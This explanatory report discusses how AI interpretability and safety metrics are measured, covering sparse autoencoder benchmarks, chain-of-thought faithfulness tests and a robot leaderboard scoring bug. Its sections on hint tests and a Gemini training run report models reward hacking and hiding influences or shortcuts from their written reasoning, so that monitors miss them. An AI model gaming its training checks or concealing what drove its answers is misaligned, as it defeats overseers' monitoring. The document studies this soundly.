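- Sparse probing picks the few latents whose activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and trains a simple classifier on them. High accuracy suggests that the SAE has gathered the concept into a few latents.
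- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained only on, say, male professors and female nurses, so that it relies partly on gender to predict profession. Researchers set the latents most associated with gender to zero and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns on balanced data.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several classes, such as professions, and sets the latents most important to one class to zero. The score is the fall in that classifier's accuracy minus the average fall in the others'.
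- Automated interpretation has a language model describe what a latent responds to, based on texts that activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions.
- RAVEL copies some latent values from one entity to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris, so that the language model places Paris in Japan. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving other facts alone, such as the language people speak in Paris.

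Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that the ranking depended on the metric. The Matryoshka design, in which smaller subsets of the latents must also reconstruct the activation by themselves, did best on absorption and on all five tests above except automated interpretation. But it ranked fifth of the seven for reconstruction among SAEs with fewer than 100 active latents. ReLU, the original design, ranked last for reconstruction but had the best single-latent sparse probing scores among SAEs with more than 200 active latents.

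SAEBench doesn't combine its metrics into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary. That is reasonable if the metrics measure different aspects of quality, but they could also disagree because some are noisy or wrong. Chanin (2026), who also co-wrote SAEBench, tested for both problems in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

### How much a score changes when researchers repeat the test

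Chanin ran each test five times, with different random seeds, on the same SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Any change in the score therefore came from the test, for instance from how it sampled texts or trained its classifiers.

These repeats show how large a gap between two SAEs has to be before it means anything. If a score has standard deviation σ between runs, the difference between two SAEs tested once each has variance 2σ². Chanin estimated σ from only five runs, so the calculation uses a *t*-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose 95% cut-off is 2.776. With *s* as the estimate of σ,

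$$\text{smallest reliable difference}=2.776\times\sqrt{2}\times s\approx 3.93\,s$$

| Test | Latents used | Mean score | *s* | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | – | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | – | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
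| SCR | 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR | 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP | 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP with ten latents, the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.010 = 0.039, which is larger than the score itself. To conclude from one run of each that a rival SAE is better, a researcher would need it to score at least 0.064, over two and a half times as much. With the 113-dataset version of sparse probing, a lead of 0.01 is enough.

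The threshold is a rough guide, because the standard deviation varied by up to a factor of about two among the four SAEs, from three families of language model, on which Chanin repeated the tests. The threshold also applies to a single comparison. Seven designs make 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, on average about one pair would pass a 95% test by luck.

More importantly, the calculation covers only repeated tests of the same SAE. Retraining the same design with another seed produces a different SAE, which can also change the score.

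### Whether the tests agree on a ranking

To compare the rankings, Chanin trained two sets of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The first set had four very different SAEs, two of the Matryoshka design and two of a design called BatchTopK, with 50 or 100 active latents each. The second had four close variants of Matryoshka that differed only in how many subsets of latents each training step used. Chanin trained each variant three times with different seeds.

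The average Spearman's rho between pairs of metrics was 0.44 for the very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the close variants, so one metric's ranking of the close variants gave almost no information about another's. Researchers more often need to compare close variants, because most new designs are small changes to existing ones.

Sparse probing with one latent and with ten produced rankings of the close variants that had a rho of −0.4. With only four SAEs, two unrelated rankings would have a rho of −0.4 or lower 37.5% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the two settings rank SAEs in opposite orders, but it also doesn't show the agreement that they ought to have.

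For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with ten latents and sparse probing with one, a different variant came first under each of the three training seeds, so a researcher who trained each variant once could have picked any of three winners. This count doesn't prove much alone, as Chanin acknowledges, because three winners picked at random from four variants would all differ 37.5% of the time. Splitting each score's variation into differences between variants, training seeds, and snapshots during training gives stronger evidence. For sparse probing with one latent, 5% of the variation came from the variant and 71% from the training seed. To rank the variants more reliably on that test, a researcher would need to train more copies of each, because rerunning the test on the same SAEs would hardly help.

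On seven scores, the variants differed by an amount that pure noise would exceed less than once in a thousand times. These scores were four basic measures, including reconstruction error, the 113-dataset version of sparse probing with one and with five latents, and RAVEL. The variant with one subset had the best reconstruction error under all three seeds, while the variant with two subsets did best on the 113-dataset sparse probing test with five latents. This may be a real difference in how the two scores rank the variants, although random picks would agree across three seeds about 6% of the time.

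Some scores also got worse as training went on. With 500 latents, both SCR and TPP fell on all four of the very different SAEs. With ten latents, SCR fell on both BatchTopK SAEs, by roughly 0.09 and 0.05 between 100 million and 1.5 billion training tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If lower scores really meant worse SAEs, researchers should stop training early.

In defence of SCR and TPP, Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that the patterns they saw with 5 to 50 latents broke down at 500, which is more than a person could reasonably inspect. But TPP also fell on all four SAEs with 50 latents, and SCR fell on the BatchTopK SAEs at every setting. A decline in either score could also reflect a real loss of quality, since the pressure for sparsity causes absorption and might make an SAE worse at separating concepts while its reconstruction improves. To tell whether a decline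 is real, researchers need SAEs whose quality they can measure directly.

### SAEs with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from a list of known features. The version that Chanin used has 16,384 features, each with its own direction. Some form hierarchies, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and some are active far more often than others. The SAE receives only the sums of these directions, and researchers can check afterwards whether it recovered the known features.

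Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, enough to represent about the most common quarter of the features. The main measure of true quality was the average match in direction between latents and features, with each latent paired with a different feature. Chanin also built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP, replacing concepts such as "French text" with "feature 1,347 is active". Chanin then compared each test's ranking of the SAEs with the true ranking.

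| Test | Latents used | Rho with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1, 4, 16 | 0.70, 0.76, 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 1, 4, 16 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.82 |
| SCR | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |
| TPP | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 |

Increasing the number of latents removed in SCR from 10 to 500 turns a fairly good ranking into a largely reversed one. This may be because a good SAE needs only a few latents for each concept, so removing 500 also removes many that the classifier needs. A worse SAE may spread a concept over many latents, and so lose fewer that the classifier needs.

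The same thing could explain why Chanin's perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even when ten latents were removed. If the unwanted concept takes up only one or two latents in the perfect SAE, removing the other eight or nine can only do harm.

SCR with ten latents still ranked the trained SAEs about as accurately as sparse probing with one latent did. Chanin advises researchers to avoid SCR altogether, but the evidence for that advice is much stronger at 500 latents than at ten. At ten, the evidence consists of the perfect SAE's low rank, the decline during training, and results on three other versions of the artificial data, where rho ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Each of those versions had only five trained SAEs, so some of that variation is probably due to chance.

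With ten latents, TPP's ranking of the SAEs was unrelated to their true quality. At every setting, TPP tracked quality better on rare features, which the SAEs had no room to represent, than on the common features they were supposed to learn.

Sparse probing tracked true quality best, but it saturates. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The remaining differences in accuracy are tiny, which probably explains why rho drops to 0.49 in that case.

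Sparse probing also doesn't test an SAE's decoder. Chanin took an SAE trained on Gemma and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent had another latent's direction. The sparse probing score only went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the automated interpretation score stayed at 0.790, because both tests use only the encoder. Scores fell on the tests that change the model's activations, from 0.697 to 0.290 on RAVEL and from 0.208 to about zero on SCR. A researcher who dropped all of those tests in favour of sparse probing would miss this kind of fault.

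Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call artificial data a "controlled lower-bound test", because an SAE that fails when activations really are sums of directions is unlikely to work on real activations, which may not have that structure. A metric that ranks SAEs wrongly on artificial data is also hard to trust, but one that ranks them correctly could still fail on a real language model. Chanin could not check automated interpretation or RAVEL this way, because they need real text or a real model.

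Researchers can also use the artificial data to test reconstruction as a metric. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on SynthSAEBench. They reported the recovery of true features and the explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the activations that an SAE reproduces. These are the results with 20 active latents.

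| Design | Explained variance | Average match with true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Korznikov and colleagues stress that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while recovering few features, and the last column supports this. But reconstruction and feature recovery put the four designs in the same order, so reconstruction still showed which SAEs were better, though not how good each one was. It did not separate the designs on the team's own simpler artificial dataset, where all four explained about 71% of the variation but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%.

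### Telling noise, disagreement and invalidity apart

Suppose design A beats design B by 0.05 on SCR with 500 latents. The smallest reliable difference is 0.086, so the lead may be noise in the test, which researchers can check by repeating the test. If A still leads, they can train both designs again with new seeds, in case the lead came from chance in training. If A leads even then but scores below B on RAVEL, the two metrics really do rank the designs differently, which may be legitimate if they measure different things. None of these steps would reveal that SCR at this setting tends to rank better SAEs lower.

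Few of the other cases allow all of these checks, though Dorna and colleagues could also test their unlearning metrics against a known truth. Chanin's evidence is still limited in places. The comparisons during training all used one language model, with three seeds for each close variant and only one for each of the very different SAEs.

Chanin's results weaken SAEBench's case for the Matryoshka design, because two of the five metrics on which it did best were SCR and TPP. A third was sparse probing, where scores fell within a narrow range, according to Karvonen and colleagues. The other two were absorption, which Chanin did not examine because it measures one specific fault, and RAVEL, which has little noise but which nobody has checked against known features. Matryoshka may still be the best design for keeping concepts separate, but the evidence is narrower than its wins on five of eight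 metrics suggest.

### SAEs against random and simple alternatives

Even a correct ranking of SAEs wouldn't show that the best one is useful, because all of them might do worse than a simpler method. It might not even show that the best one learned anything meaningful in training.

Korznikov and colleagues tested the second possibility by training SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. One version had random decoder directions, another had a random encoder, and a third had decoder directions that could change during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. These are the scores for the BatchTopK design on Gemma 2 2B.

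| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's summary says that the random baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. The 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every test. Across three sets of activations from two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

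The third baseline is also less random than it sounds. It keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so training can account for up to 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the direction's squared length. Even so, a random decoder with a sparse probing score of 0.692 is a serious warning. An SAE that scores 0.70 has barely beaten random directions, even though it is well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, one will often match a concept by luck.

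Korznikov and colleagues recommend training these baselines alongside every new design and reporting the gap between the two on each metric. The gap would show how much of each score depends on what the SAE learned, though it would add little to a ranking of SAEs.

Instead of using sparse probing, researchers can train a classifier directly on the activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from the same five plus classifiers built on SAEs. With plenty of data, they picked an SAE classifier on 14 tasks, but adding SAE classifiers to the options slightly lowered average performance on new examples. Adding them didn't help when training examples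 were scarce or unbalanced either. In separate comparisons with mislabelled training data or altered test examples, SAE classifiers did no better than plain logistic regression.

How often SAE classifiers beat ordinary methods depended on which tokens each could use. When both used only the last token of a text, the SAE classifiers did better on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when only the SAE classifiers could use every token, and fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods could too. Reporting only the 19.6% figure would have been an unequal comparison, like a paper giving its own jailbreak more attempts than the others it tests.

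SAEs had some successes. One latent recognised ungrammatical sentences that a standard dataset had labelled as correct, and it was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on these mislabelled sentences. But logistic regression was also able to reveal the labelling errors.

The 113 datasets in this study became the larger version of sparse probing, the test that Chanin found most reliable. They therefore provide one of the better rankings of SAEs, as well as some of the best evidence that SAEs are poorly suited to probing. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing with the newer designs.

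Results on steering, changing a model's activations to make it write about a chosen concept, have been similar. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs, and that asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on its fluency, how well it follows the instruction and how well it includes the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

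Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was partly unfair to SAEs because the latents had unreliable labels. They matched latents to the tags users put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches for each forum, and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several forums, SAEs then performed about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had done much better than SAEs in *AxBench*.

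Some of this gain probably came from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. But easier concepts alone would not explain why the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept. Better labels can therefore change where SAEs rank against fine-tuning. Prompting still had the higher overall score. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with SAEs as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for research than in a product.

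## Written reasoning scored by what it admits

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this text, called a chain of thought, is a much easier way to learn what a model is doing than training a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes chains of thought as a boon for safety researchers, but they help only if they mention what influenced the answer. If a model copies from a leaked answer key and then writes a tidy derivation, someone who reads the derivation learns nothing about the copying. As with heatmaps, researchers call reasoning "faithful" if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer, and they measure this in several ways.

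### The hint test

The most common test plants an influence and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. A researcher:

1. asks the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer;
2. asks again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B;
3. keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer;
4. decides whether the reasoning in each of those cases acknowledges the hint.

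The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. A switch is good evidence that the hint mattered, although a model can also change its answer by chance. Judging whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint leaves more room for choice. The researcher can use a list of keywords, a trained classifier or a language model, and each can apply a different standard.

Suppose a model switches to B on three chemistry questions after seeing the professor's remark. In the first reasoning trace, the model derives B from the chemistry and never mentions the professor. In the second, it notes that the professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and "also" arrives at B. In the third, it writes that it is unsure and will go with the professor. A keyword rule that searches for "professor" counts the second and third traces as honest. A strict judge that requires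 the trace to give the hint as a reason for the answer counts only the third.

Two models that differ in how often they produce each kind of trace can swap places. Suppose each has 100 switched answers.

| | Never mentioned | Mentioned in passing | Given as a reason | Keyword score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 10 | 80 | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| Model Q | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60% | 40% |

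Model P is better for learning that a hint was present, and model Q is better for learning why the model chose its answer. Keyword matching can also misclassify written reasoning, as it does refusals. For example, it can count "I will ignore the professor" as an admission of using the hint because the sentence contains the word "professor".

### The same traces under three classifiers

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much this choice matters for real models. Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered 498 exam and science questions, each with five types of hint. The hints included a professor's suggestion, a claim that the model had already given a certain answer, and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Young scored the reasoning in all of them in three ways.

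The first classifier searched for 38 keyword patterns. The second used the same patterns, then passed any trace without a match to three language models, which decided by majority vote. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. These are the percentages of traces that each classifier counted as faithful.

| Model | Keywords | Keywords plus panel | Sonnet |
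|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 (1st) | 98.9 (1st) | 68.3 (7th) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4 (2nd) | 97.6 (2nd) | 89.9 (1st) |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 93.2 (3rd) | 96.0 (3rd) | 75.3 (4th) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 (4th) | 94.8 (4th) | 74.8 (5th) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4 (6th) | 94.7 (5th) | 84.9 (2nd) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.5 (5th) | 91.2 (6th) | 73.1 (6th) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9 (7th) | 80.2 (7th) | 56.9 (10th) |
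| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 67.6 (8th) | 75.1 (8th) | 62.8 (8th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 (9th) | 71.9 (9th) | 81.0 (3rd) |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5 (11th) | 67.4 (10th) | 60.9 (9th) |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 (10th) | 66.5 (11th) | 56.3 (11th) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 (12th) | 37.1 (12th) | 39.7 (12th) |
| *All traces* | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B falls from first under the panel to seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. Young reports a Spearman's rho of 0.67 between the two rankings, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90. The rankings order 15 of the 66 pairs of models differently, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.55. Of those 15 pairs, 11 involve at least one of Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and tau among the other ten models is 0.82.

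The biggest changes are unlikely to be due to chance. All three classifiers scored the same text, about 1,000 traces for each model, and OLMo-3.1-32B trails DeepSeek-R1 by 23 points under the panel but leads it by six under Sonnet. However, Step-3.5-Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 score too close together under Sonnet to rank reliably.

Young remarks that the cheapest and most expensive classifiers, keywords and Sonnet, agree more closely with each other than either does with the panel. This is true of the overall rates (74.4% and 69.7%, against 82.6%) but not of the rankings. The keyword ranking has a tau of 0.94 with the panel's and only 0.48 with Sonnet's. A researcher who used keywords as a free substitute for Sonnet because their averages were similar would get quite a different order of models. The panel's ranking stays close to the keyword ranking because the panel sees only traces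 that the keywords missed. It can add admissions, but it can't reject a trace that mentions the hint in passing. (The keyword figures need some caution, since the paper's separate breakdown by type of hint implies an overall rate of about 82%.)

Most of the disagreement comes from hints that appeal to someone's opinion. For these, the panel's rate was 97.3% and Sonnet's was 53.9%. Only the panel counted 883 of the traces as faithful, and only Sonnet counted two others. Typically, the model mentioned a professor's suggestion and then presented its own analysis as the reason for its answer. For hints about how a grader would mark the question, the rates were 80.6% and 77.7%. Sonnet's rate was higher than the panel's for metadata hints, where Sonnet accepted vague phrases such as "expected format" as references to the hint.

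This may explain part of Qwen3.5-27B's fall. The table pools all five types of hint, and each model is scored only on the hints that changed its answers. A model that changes its answers mainly in response to professors' hints would lose most under Sonnet, even if it acknowledged each type of hint as often as the other models did. Ranking the models separately for each type of hint would show how much of the reversal remains.

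The score also leaves out how often hints change a model's answer. With Sonnet as the judge, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged influential hints at fairly similar rates, 73.1% and 68.3%. But MiniMax-M2.5 switched to the hinted answer 554 times and Qwen3.5-27B 1,308 times, so by Sonnet's standard they failed to acknowledge the hint about 149 and 415 times, respectively. A user worried about hidden influences would probably care more about these totals than about the rates.

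Young had no human labels and doesn't claim any of the classifiers is right. The best definition depends on the purpose. A passing mention may be enough for someone monitoring a model for misconduct, because it shows them where to look. It isn't enough for a doctor who relies on the stated reasons for a diagnosis, because those may not be the reasons that determined the answer. Sonnet's verdicts may also depend on its instructions, as the judge's did in harm benchmarks.

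The choice of classifier also makes it hard to compare papers. Young cites Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. In Young's study, it scored 94.8% under the panel and 74.8% under Sonnet. The prompts and model versions also differed, so the classifiers explain only some of that gap.

### When a penalty makes the reasoning look cleaner

Scores based on admission can also go wrong if training changes what a model writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is getting a high training score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

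Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives three measurements from this run. The first and third rows below are scaled so that the value at the start of training is 100.

| Metric | Start of training | End of training | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | 100 | 39 | End |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention | 11.2% | 36.4% | Start |
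| Features of solutions associated with hacking | 100 | 126 | Start |

Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took silently more than tripled, to over a third. The solutions also showed more signs of hacking. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would miss the silent shortcuts, see a large safety gain, and might keep the penalty.

The 61% drop is in how often certain terms appeared, not in how many hacks the model discussed. If the features in the third row track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80, or by only 10%. The model may have used the terms less often in each trace, or stopped using them in traces where it didn't hack. Either way, the drop in the use of these terms greatly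 overstates any improvement in behaviour.

In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence about the hacking itself, which might have increased during training without the penalty. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to others. Dragan and Popa present the result as a reason Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

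To measure silent hacking, researchers must detect hacks without relying on the reasoning. In the hint test, they use the switched answer. Google had to identify hacks from the solutions, and neither the 11.2% nor the 36.4% includes any that its method missed.

### Tests that alter the reasoning

Other tests check whether the model uses its written reasoning, regardless of what that reasoning admits. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. They also inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there before asking for an answer again. If the answer never changes, the model had probably chosen it before writing the reasoning.

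Let *m*(*t*) be the share of answers that stay the same when the model sees only the first fraction *t* of its reasoning. The score for cutting is the area over this curve:

$$\text{AOC}=1-\int_0^1 m(t)\,dt$$

A score of 0 means that cutting the reasoning never changed the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The score was 0.44 for algebra problems and 0.02 for easy school science questions. Adding mistakes gave higher scores, from 0.07 to 0.52, but ordered 27 of the 28 pairs of tasks the same way. These two alterations agreed much more closely than Young's classifiers did, though they ranked tasks for one model instead of ranking models. The traces averaged only four sentences, so the figures are weak evidence about current reasoning models.

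Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. This didn't improve accuracy over having no reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come from the extra computing time. When they reworded the reasoning, performance stayed about the same, which is evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing.

Researchers have also used such tests to rank methods. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compared ordinary reasoning with prompts that split a question into smaller ones. It rated the splitting methods as more faithful because models using them changed their answers much more often when the reasoning was corrupted.

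The scoring of an alteration test involves choices too. Lanham and colleagues counted changed answers, while *LIFT* (2025) uses the fall in the log-probability of the answer. With *q* as the question, *a* as the answer and *r*₁ to *r*ₙ as the steps of reasoning, the score for cutting from step *i* onward is

$$s_i=\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_n)-\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

Suppose a question has two options. If cutting the reasoning lowers the probability of the model's answer from 0.99 to 0.60, the answer stays the same but *s*ᵢ is 0.50. If it lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer changes but *s*ᵢ is only 0.04. The two rules rank these cases in opposite orders.

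### Why admission and use are different constructs

The three chemistry traces show how the two families of tests can conflict. In the first trace, the model hides the professor's influence, so the trace fails the hint test. But if the model works out its answer from that faulty chemistry, changing a step may change the answer, and the trace would then pass the alteration test. In the third trace, the most candid of the three, the model openly defers to the professor, so the trace passes the hint test. It probably fails the alteration test, because deleting the sentence about deferring leaves the professor's remark in the prompt, and the answer is likely to stay the same.

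Ability also affects the two tests differently. A model that can answer a question without reasoning has little need to use what it writes. The model that Lanham and colleagues tested answered 96% of the easy science questions correctly with or without reasoning. They also found that larger, more capable models scored as less faithful on most tasks. Those models may have needed the reasoning less, and the result doesn't show that they were less open about what influenced them. Lanham and colleagues caution that reasoning can be faithful even if it is written after the answer is settled, and unfaithful even if the model uses it.

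In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava recently compared several metrics on questions that require combining multiple facts and found that such conflicts are common. Other metrics rated many of the traces that failed the hint test as faithful, including more than half in some models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since a short text can't describe everything that happens inside a model. A forum essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, makes a similar point about people, whose explanations also leave out some of what influenced them.

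This is a good objection to treating every omission as deception, but it is less convincing as a defence of leaving out the hint, because a hint that changed the answer is one of the influences a reader would most want to know about. Passing another metric does not cancel the failure if that metric did not measure whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

Using a metric called faithful@*k*, Zaman and Srivastava also found that models acknowledge hints much more often with a larger reasoning budget. As with jailbreaks, a score that allows several attempts can be much higher than the score for one. The higher score may show that a model can mention the hint, but someone monitoring a deployed model usually has only the one trace that came with the answer.

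An alteration test might also have missed the problem in Google's training run. A model can plan a shortcut in its reasoning without using terms associated with hacking. Cutting that reasoning would change the solution, so the model would score well for using its reasoning even as it became harder to monitor.

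## Robot policies ranked before and after a change to the scoring code

A simulator records where every object is at every moment, so researchers who test a robot in one don't need a judge to decide what happened, but they still need code to turn those records into a safety score. Jiang (2026), in *Rewarding Success as Risk*, audited the code behind one public leaderboard and found that an update reversed the order of two robot controllers, even though each controller's movements were exactly the same under both versions.

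### How the leaderboard measures safety

The controllers, called policies, are vision-language-action models, which choose a robot arm's movements from camera images and a written instruction, such as to put a mango on a bowl. *VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 170 simulated tasks, and its leaderboard. Five groups of tasks test safety, for example by placing fragile or moving obstacles near the arm. Each group has three levels of difficulty, L0 to L2.

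For each group and level, the leaderboard reports a success rate and a cumulative cost, and readers take a lower cost to mean a safer policy. If an episode has *L* steps and there are *K* kinds of violation, its cost is

$$\text{CC}=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\left(c_{1t}+c_{2t}+\dots+c_{Kt}\right)$$

Here *c*ₖₜ is the penalty for a violation of kind *k* at step *t*, or zero if there was none. The code adds 10 for each violation it detects. It checks for some violations, such as the gripper touching an obstacle, at every step, but checks whether an object has fallen only when the episode ends.

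In July 2026, the benchmark's developers rewrote the evaluator, the code that calculates the cost, and labelled the change a non-breaking bug fix. Among other things, they changed the definition of a fall and when a fall adds to the cost.

| | Released evaluator | Revised evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| An object has fallen if | its position or angle is too far from a stored starting pose | it tilts more than 30° |
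| Falls add to the cost of | successful episodes only | all episodes |

### Falls that never happened

The released evaluator often stored the wrong starting pose. In the tasks with moving obstacles (DynamicObstacles), the program placed each object at a random angle, stored that angle, and then moved the object to a fixed starting position without updating the record. Teapots typically ended up 38° to 102° away from their stored angle, so the evaluator counted them as toppled. A second bug, in the order of the four numbers that describe a rotation, lowered the angle that counted as a fall from about 29° to 11°. In the tasks with static obstacles, the stored height was about 7 cm above the object's resting place, and any drop of more than 5 cm counted as a fall.

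Jiang isolated this fault with a policy that never moves the robot, so any reported fall must be false. The released evaluator marked teapots as fallen in 1,352 of 1,560 checks and static objects as fallen in all 1,950. It never marked mugs, whose stored poses were correct, as fallen. The revised evaluator reported no falls in 5,720 checks of the same scenes.

The released evaluator added cost for falls only after a success, so a robot that never moves would still have had a cost of zero on the leaderboard. False falls therefore raised the cost of policies that completed the task but not of those that ran out of time. On DynamicObstacles L0, they added an average of 6.85 to the cost of each success.

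### How a charge on success reverses a ranking

Suppose policy A succeeds in 90% of episodes and policy B in 40%. A does an average of 1 point of actual damage per episode, and B does 4. The evaluator also wrongly adds 10 points of damage to every successful episode.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 40% |
| Cost of real damage | 1 | 4 |
| False charges | 9 | 4 |
| Total cost | 10 | 8 |

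B looks safer even though it does four times as much damage. The order reverses when μ(*s*_A − *s*_B) is larger than A's real lead, where μ is the false charge and *s*_A and *s*_B are the success rates. Here, μ(*s*_A − *s*_B) is 10 × 0.5 = 5, and A's real lead is 3. A false charge of 5 would have moved the gap by only 2.5, and A would have stayed first.

### The same episodes under both evaluators

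Jiang compared two real policies, π₀ and the smaller SmolVLA, on DynamicObstacles L0. Jiang recorded 500 episodes of π₀ and 600 of SmolVLA, replayed the recorded actions, and scored them with the other evaluator. Jiang accepted only replays that reproduced the original episode exactly, so any difference in cost had to come from the scoring.

| | π₀ | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89.4% | 36.0% |
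| Released evaluator, cost per success | 7.08 | 10.23 |
| Released evaluator, cost per failure | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| **Released evaluator, overall** | **6.36** | **3.92** |
| Revised evaluator, cost per success | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Revised evaluator, cost per failure | 6.96 | 23.71 |
| **Revised evaluator, overall** | **1.08** | **15.30** |

SmolVLA looks safer than π₀ under the released evaluator and much more dangerous under the revised one. The released evaluator penalizes π₀ less per success and slightly less per failure, but more overall, because successes draw large penalties and π₀ has far more of them. When Jiang removed the penalties for falls, SmolVLA went from leading by 2.44 to trailing by 0.15, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

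Jiang then used the motionless robot to predict costs on the next level, L1. The false charge per success, multiplied by the number of successes on teapot tasks, was within 8% of the actual fall cost for all three policies tested. The test was somewhat one-sided because the evaluator's maximum charge kept the actual cost from exceeding the prediction by more than 17%, but the actual cost could easily have been too low to match the prediction.

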